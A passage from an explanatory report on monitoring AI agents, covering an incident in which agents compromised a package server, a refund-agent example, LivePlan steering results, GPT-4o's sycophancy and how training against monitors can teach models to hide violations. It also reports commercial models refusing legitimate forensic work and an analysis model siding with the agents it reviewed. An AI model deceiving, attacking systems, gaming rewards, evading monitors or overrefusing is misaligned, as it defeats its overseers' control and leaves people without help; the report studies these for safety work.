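The investigators' own tools then made the episode sound less serious. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary of the transcript did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that either was lying, but they found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, a serious weakness in a model used to judge other agents.

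### The work of reconstructing an incident

The investigators had six days at OpenAI to study these transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, compared with less than a cent per run for Huawei's LiteTrajEval. The comparison is very rough, because the investigators searched the same material repeatedly and ran other experiments, but it shows that a full investigation costs far more than routine screening.

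Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two datasets. They say they could not rule out deliberate deception by the model. They believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human could have read the material in six days.

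To check whether their collection of transcripts was complete, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had gaps, so the collection contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

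Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face says it would usually take. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because the log contained real attack commands and their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before they need one.

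These records can't show how often similar behaviour occurred elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

### Gaps across organisations

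OpenAI has large security teams and unusual access to its own models, so its experience may not be typical. Rao and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gathered a broader range of views in three workshops in April and May 2025. Participants included staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. They began with 23 that either described monitoring in real use or proposed ways to measure deployed systems, and found the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme. From this material, the researchers identified six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the table apply them to the refund agent.

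| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of refunds that are correct |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failures of the tool that sends codes |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people and of high quality? | Whether customers understand a refusal |
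| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Strangers with stolen order numbers |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Refunds that consumer law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Effects beyond the shop's own customers |

A single event can belong to several of these categories. When OpenAI's package server failed on 4 July, it looked like an operational problem until responders found that agents had compromised the server. If separate teams handle operations, security and model behaviour, each may see only part of the problem. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must respond to an incident and who can decide to stop the agents.

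Rao and colleagues list several technical gaps, including how to log activity across many connected systems and how to identify deceptive behaviour. They also describe difficulty expanding systems quickly and hiring staff who can work with AI. Open questions include how often to monitor a system and how to balance automated checks with human ones. OpenAI's monitors differ in how often they check, since one reads finished sessions and the other follows a run as it develops.

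The study collects expert views and published examples, but doesn't measure how many companies have each problem. Its workshops took place more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, when fewer people had experience with agents that work for days. Its list is therefore better evidence of what practitioners found difficult in 2025 than of how well companies monitor agents now. Company accounts, including Anthropic's accounts of its quality problems, don't show this either, because companies choose which incidents to publish.

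Another barrier on the list is that organisations share too little information about incidents. The Hugging Face attack shows why this can matter. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI made contact the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package server. Each company held part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker only when they compared it.

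## What happens when the measurements are used to change the agent

When a company uses measurements to improve its agent, the agent can come to score well without doing its job any better. The more directly the scores shape the agent, the greater this risk.

### One record for each run

If a shop keeps its refund results in one system and its rule checks in another, nobody can identify the refunds that were correct but skipped the checks. The shop therefore needs a single record for each run that holds both the result and the checks.

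| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Model, instructions, tools and refund limit in use that day |
| Request | Return of a kettle, order 1182 |
| Output | £40 paid, amount right, recipient unconfirmed |
| Rules | Verification skipped, date check skipped |
| Difference from baseline | Two fewer tool calls than usual |
| Later evidence | None yet |
| Response | Flagged for review after the payment |
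| Trace | Link to the full trace |

The recipient stays "unconfirmed" until a complaint or a disputed payment arrives, or until an agreed period such as 60 days passes without one. If the shop counted unconfirmed payments as correct, each new version of the agent would look better than older ones because there had been less time to discover its bad refunds. The rules also need an "unknown" value for tools that nobody recorded.

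AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* recommends collecting feedback on whether each tool call succeeded, whether the agent completed the task correctly and whether the customer achieved their goal. An agent that skips both checks but issues the correct refund can pass all three, so the shop has to add its own tests of whether the agent followed the rules.

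### What each kind of run should trigger

| | Both checks done | Both checks skipped |
|---|---|---|
| **Right refund** | Count it as a success. After a person has read it, the shop may store it as a good example. | Record a deviation and look for the cause. Turn the run into a test, but never store it as a good example. |
| **Wrong refund** | Recover the overpayment. Look for a cause other than the checks, such as a misread price. | Try to recover the money, block unverified refunds at once, and search for other runs with the same gap. |

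The £360 overpayment happened because the agent misread prices, so a rule that compares the refund with the price paid would address the fault. The shop could easily mistake the cause and tell the agent to verify customers more strictly, but that would slow down genuine customers and the agent would still misread prices.

A correct refund made without the checks can do the most damage to the feedback loop, because a shop that selects examples by their results will treat it as one to copy. Suppose the agent skips both checks in 10% of runs, and 98% of those refunds are correct. If the shop stores every run with a correct refund as an example, about one example in ten will show the agent paying without checking. If it keeps only the shortest successful runs to save money, almost all the examples could show this, because skipping the checks makes a run shorter.

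Discarding the run would also be a mistake, because the shop can turn it into a test in which the customer enters a wrong code.

### Correcting an agent during a run

The shop can act on what it learns at three speeds.

| Loop | What changes | Time | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | The next steps of one run | Seconds or minutes | Bad advice spoils a run that was going well |
| New release | Instructions, tools or permissions | Days or weeks | The change fixes known cases and breaks others |
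| Retraining | The model | Weeks or months | The model learns to satisfy the score |

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tests steering on agents that fix reported problems in software projects. The paper's system, LivePlan, intervenes after the agent proposes an action but before the action takes effect. A program adds the proposed action to two descriptions of the run. One is a graph in which each distinct action is a point and arrows show the order, so an arrow back to an earlier point means the agent is repeating itself. The other is the sequence of phases the agent has gone through: finding the bug, reproducing it, writing a patch and validating the patch. If the agent tries to submit its work and the sequence contains no validation, the agent has skipped a phase.

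The program rejects actions that skip a phase or continue a repeated loop, up to five times in a row. When the agent revisits something or spends more than seven consecutive steps in one phase, the program lets it continue but adds advice. The advice is either a prepared message or a suggestion from a stronger model, which the system consults at most once every five steps. The stronger model recommends only the next step.

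In one run without steering, an agent based on DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete patch, got stuck on test scripts that wouldn't start, and gave up at step 55. With LivePlan, the program detected the long validation phase at step 22. The stronger model advised the agent to leave the tests and look at the core logic, and the agent submitted a working patch at step 33.

Liu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified and the Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type.

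| Agent's model | SWE-bench Pro, alone | SWE-bench Pro, steered | SWE-bench Verified, alone | SWE-bench Verified, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 34.1% | 38.2% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 28.4% | 37.8% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 58.0% | 74.2% | 79.2% |

The gains range from 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points, at an average extra cost of $0.08 per task. Some of the gains are probably due to luck. The researchers ran the unaided agents twice on SWE-bench Pro and kept only the tasks with the same result both times, which were 80–88% of the total. On those tasks, the gains were 3.4 to 9.9 points. Their figures imply that the unaided Gemini agent solved an average of about 17% of all the tasks over the two runs, so its 13.2% baseline in the main comparison was low. Measured from 17%, the largest gain would be about 11 points instead of 15.2.

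The stronger model's advice mattered more than the detection. Prepared messages alone raised SWE-bench Pro scores by only 1.7 to 5.8 points. A company should therefore also compare steering with giving the whole task to the stronger model.

Detection did help limit harm. The table adds up the results for the three agents on SWE-bench Pro, counting the runs in which each method intervened.

| Method | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
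|---|---|---|
| A new plan after a complete run, then a second run | 63 | 60 |
| LivePlan with prepared messages only | 68 | 44 |
| Stronger model consulted every five steps | 99 | 44 |
| Full LivePlan | 92 | 11 |

Some of these changes would have happened in any second run. Still, consulting the stronger model on a schedule turned four times as many successes into failures as consulting it only when the program detected a problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model asked for advice tends to find something wrong. In one run, just after the agent had opened the faulty code, the scheduled adviser told it to keep exploring.

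LivePlan intervened in 83–94% of runs on SWE-bench Pro, so it is not a detector of rare faults. A run counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's tests, which is a lower standard than a maintainer's approval. For the refund agent, a prepared message that names the missing check would probably be enough.

### Changing instructions and tools between releases

Steering affects only the current run because it leaves the agent's instructions unchanged, while a change to the instructions affects every run. AWS therefore advises companies to validate such changes before deployment and not to let agents modify themselves while they are running. Feedback from live use is noisy, and a bad automatic update would reach every copy of the agent at once.

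Suppose the refund agent could rewrite its own instructions after each bad rating. Customers will often give a bad rating when the agent refuses to refund a purchase more than 30 days old, so the agent could learn to stop checking the purchase date. Each rewrite would look like a response to customers' wishes.

Huo and colleagues recommend turning lessons from past runs into reusable skills for the agent, and want companies to confirm that the agent then improves on similar tasks. They warn that learned skills can be wrong or contradict each other, and ask who audits an agent that changes its own behaviour. A company can follow both their advice and AWS's by treating each new skill as a proposed change that waits for the next release.

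The shop groups its records by likely cause to find out what to change. AWS suggests sorting feedback into quality issues, missing capabilities, tool failures and misaligned behaviour, and by severity and affected component. Sorting by severity keeps a few serious reports from getting lost among hundreds of minor alerts. Suppose the agent skipped verification 40 times in a week, and in 31 of those runs the service that sends codes was down. Those 31 runs point to a tool failure that new wording in the instructions wouldn't fix. The shop should repair the service and tell the agent to pass customers to an employee when the service is down.

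An engineer can propose a change, but someone responsible for the refund policy should approve it, since a new version may complete more requests by applying the policy less strictly. Neither the agent nor the judge model that scores it should make the decision. OpenAI separates these roles for its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to staff use, and again before release to outside customers. An advisory group may examine the decision.

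Before writing the change, the shop should set aside part of each group of cases. If it has 100 runs with skipped checks, an engineer could study 60 and not look at the other 40 until the new version is ready. The final test also needs requests with altered facts, such as the wrong code, and ordinary requests, because the new version may refuse genuine customers. OpenAI likewise built new tests from the failures of the long-running model it withdrew from its staff.

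AWS recommends testing several alternative instructions and deploying the best. The winner's test score overstates its quality. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 90%, and the shop tests each on 100 cases, the best will score about 95% by luck. The shop should therefore test the winner again on new cases. Held-back cases also become less reliable with reuse, because every revision made after seeing the results fits the agent a little more closely to those cases.

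After these tests, the shop releases the new version to a small share of customers. With 500 runs a day, a 5% share gives 175 runs in a week. A fault that occurs in 2% of runs has a 97% chance of appearing at least once that week, but a fault that occurs in one run in 1,000 has only a 16% chance. A gradual release is therefore likely to reveal common faults but not rare ones, though it limits the damage rare ones cause. According to AWS, the step teams most often skip is comparing the results before and after a change.

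To reverse a release quickly, the shop has to store the old instructions, tools and permissions together, since old instructions may not work with new tools. It should also decide in advance what triggers a reversal, such as a single payment to an unverified customer.

The loop can also fail silently. A week without flagged runs may mean that the agent behaved well or that the monitor stopped receiving traces. AWS recommends alarms for how much feedback the company collects, how long that feedback takes to process and how often the evaluations run.

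### Retraining on user ratings

In retraining, the developer adjusts the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a common method, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the developer rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles, and whether users like it. The result depends on how much weight each signal has.

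Adding a new signal can change which answer training favours. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the original signals and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the original signals alone favours the candid answer. If user ratings get 30% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favours the flattering answer.

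Something similar seems to have happened to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. It was answering chats rather than working as an agent, but the feedback loop was the same. OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

The combined update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behaviour, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company chose to launch the update despite the testers' unease, because users had responded well.

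| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update to ChatGPT's users |
| 25–27 April | Staff watch early use and feedback, and conclude by Sunday that the model is not behaving as intended |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation |

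The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published a few days before the full account. In that statement, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. It was more cautious about the cause in the full account. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with and without the ratings, so their exact contribution is unknown.

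The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to training. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test too. The testers' judgment was valuable because it was independent of the ratings.

This case shows that an output measure can become misleading when a developer trains on it. It doesn't show that a company has to watch an agent's steps, because anyone can see flattery in the reply. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each launch and hold back a model over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

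### Why rewarding one part of a job can harm the rest

Economists had described this problem in human work decades earlier. In 1991, Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom extended the theory of incentives to workers who divide their attention among several tasks. They showed that a strong reward for the task an employer can measure draws effort away from the tasks it can't. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do better with a fixed salary, even if it can measure the other task perfectly.

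Suppose a human clerk needs four minutes to process a refund request and two more to check it, so the clerk handles 80 requests in an eight-hour day. The shop can count requests but can't see the checks, and it introduces a bonus of 50p per request. The clerk can now skip the checks, handle 120 requests and earn £60 in bonuses instead of £40. If 2% of requests are invalid and each refund is £40, the shop loses about £96 a day on wrong refunds. The bonus brings the cost of the scheme to £156 a day, so it pays off only if the 40 extra requests are worth more than that.

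Training can have the same effect on an AI agent. Suppose each run earns 1 point for a correct result and loses 0.015 points for every tool call, to discourage slow work. Before deductions for other calls, an agent that does both checks averages 0.97 points, because it always gets the result right but loses 0.03 for the two calls. An agent that skips both is right 98% of the time and averages 0.98. Training would favour the agent that skips the checks. Its advantage is even larger if the shop never discovers some of the payments to strangers.

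Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that it can help to put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, so that strong incentives for the first don't draw effort away from the second. The shop can do something similar by giving verification to a separate program that controls the refund tool, so that the agent can't gain anything by skipping verification.

### Whether to reward good behaviour or only audit it

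One response to this problem is to reward the behaviour as well as the result. Training that rewards only the result gives the agent no reason to keep a check that rarely changes it. Liu and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, rewards for following guidance at each step, because training only for final success may encourage fragile solutions that the agent has barely tested. Another reason for their proposal is that in nearly all the runs that LivePlan spoiled, the advice was right but the agent failed to follow it.

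The opposing argument is that a monitor stops being reliable once the agent trains against it, because the agent can improve its score either by breaking fewer rules or by breaking them in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Researchers found in 2025 that such training can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour without removing it.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule 100 times in 100,000 runs. The monitor flags 60 of these violations and misses the other 40. The developer then penalises every flagged run until no flags remain.

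| After training | Flags | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops all 60 flagged violations | 0 | 40 |
| The agent stops 30 and hides the other 30 | 0 | 70 |
| The agent hides all 60 | 0 | 100 |

The monitor gives the same reading in all three cases. Supporters of rewarding behaviour can point out that the first two are still improvements, but opponents can reply that the developer no longer knows which case applies and that the hidden violations may be the more serious ones.

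The risk of rewarding an agent based on a measure depends largely on the kind of measure. The refund agent can't easily fake a verification service's log, so rewarding it for successfully verifying the right customer carries a fairly small risk. Using a judge model's score of the trace is riskier, because the agent might learn phrases or sequences of steps that the judge scores highly. Using written reasoning carries the greatest risk, because the agent can change what it writes without changing what it does.

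OpenAI similarly supports penalising bad actions while keeping a model's reasoning for monitoring. In September 2026, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before it continues training an advanced model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that automated graders should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment but should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not how companies use a finished model.

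The drawback of withholding an agent's reasoning from graders is that they will reward cheating that shows up only in the reasoning, not in the agent's actions or output. People who read the reasoning separately can still discover the problem and fix the test, but the model may already have learned from the reward.

The separation is also hard to maintain. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding that earlier error. The exposure weakens the case for trusting these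 models' reasoning, though it doesn't prove that they learned to hide anything.

Even an audit can put some pressure on the agent. A developer that trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest flags may choose the version that hides its violations best. A shop that picks between sets of instructions by counting flags runs the same risk. Choosing among ten versions is a far weaker pressure than millions of training updates.

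Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by training copies of one model on the same tasks with four rewards: results alone, results plus logged rule checks, results plus a judge that reads the agent's actions, and results plus a judge that reads both its actions and its reasoning. They would then count each copy's violations using evidence that was not available to any of the graders, such as outside payment records.

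They would also have to measure whether the monitor still works. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and says it evaluates this during training and before deployment. In the experiment, about 200 known violations from each copy would usually be enough to detect a fall in the monitor's recall from 90% to 80%.

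If a behaviour reward cut the true number of violations and recall stayed the same, developers would have good reason to use it. If flags fell much faster than violations, they should reserve that measure for audits. The researchers would need to repeat the count at several stages of training, because a model might first learn to follow the rule and only later learn to avoid the monitor.
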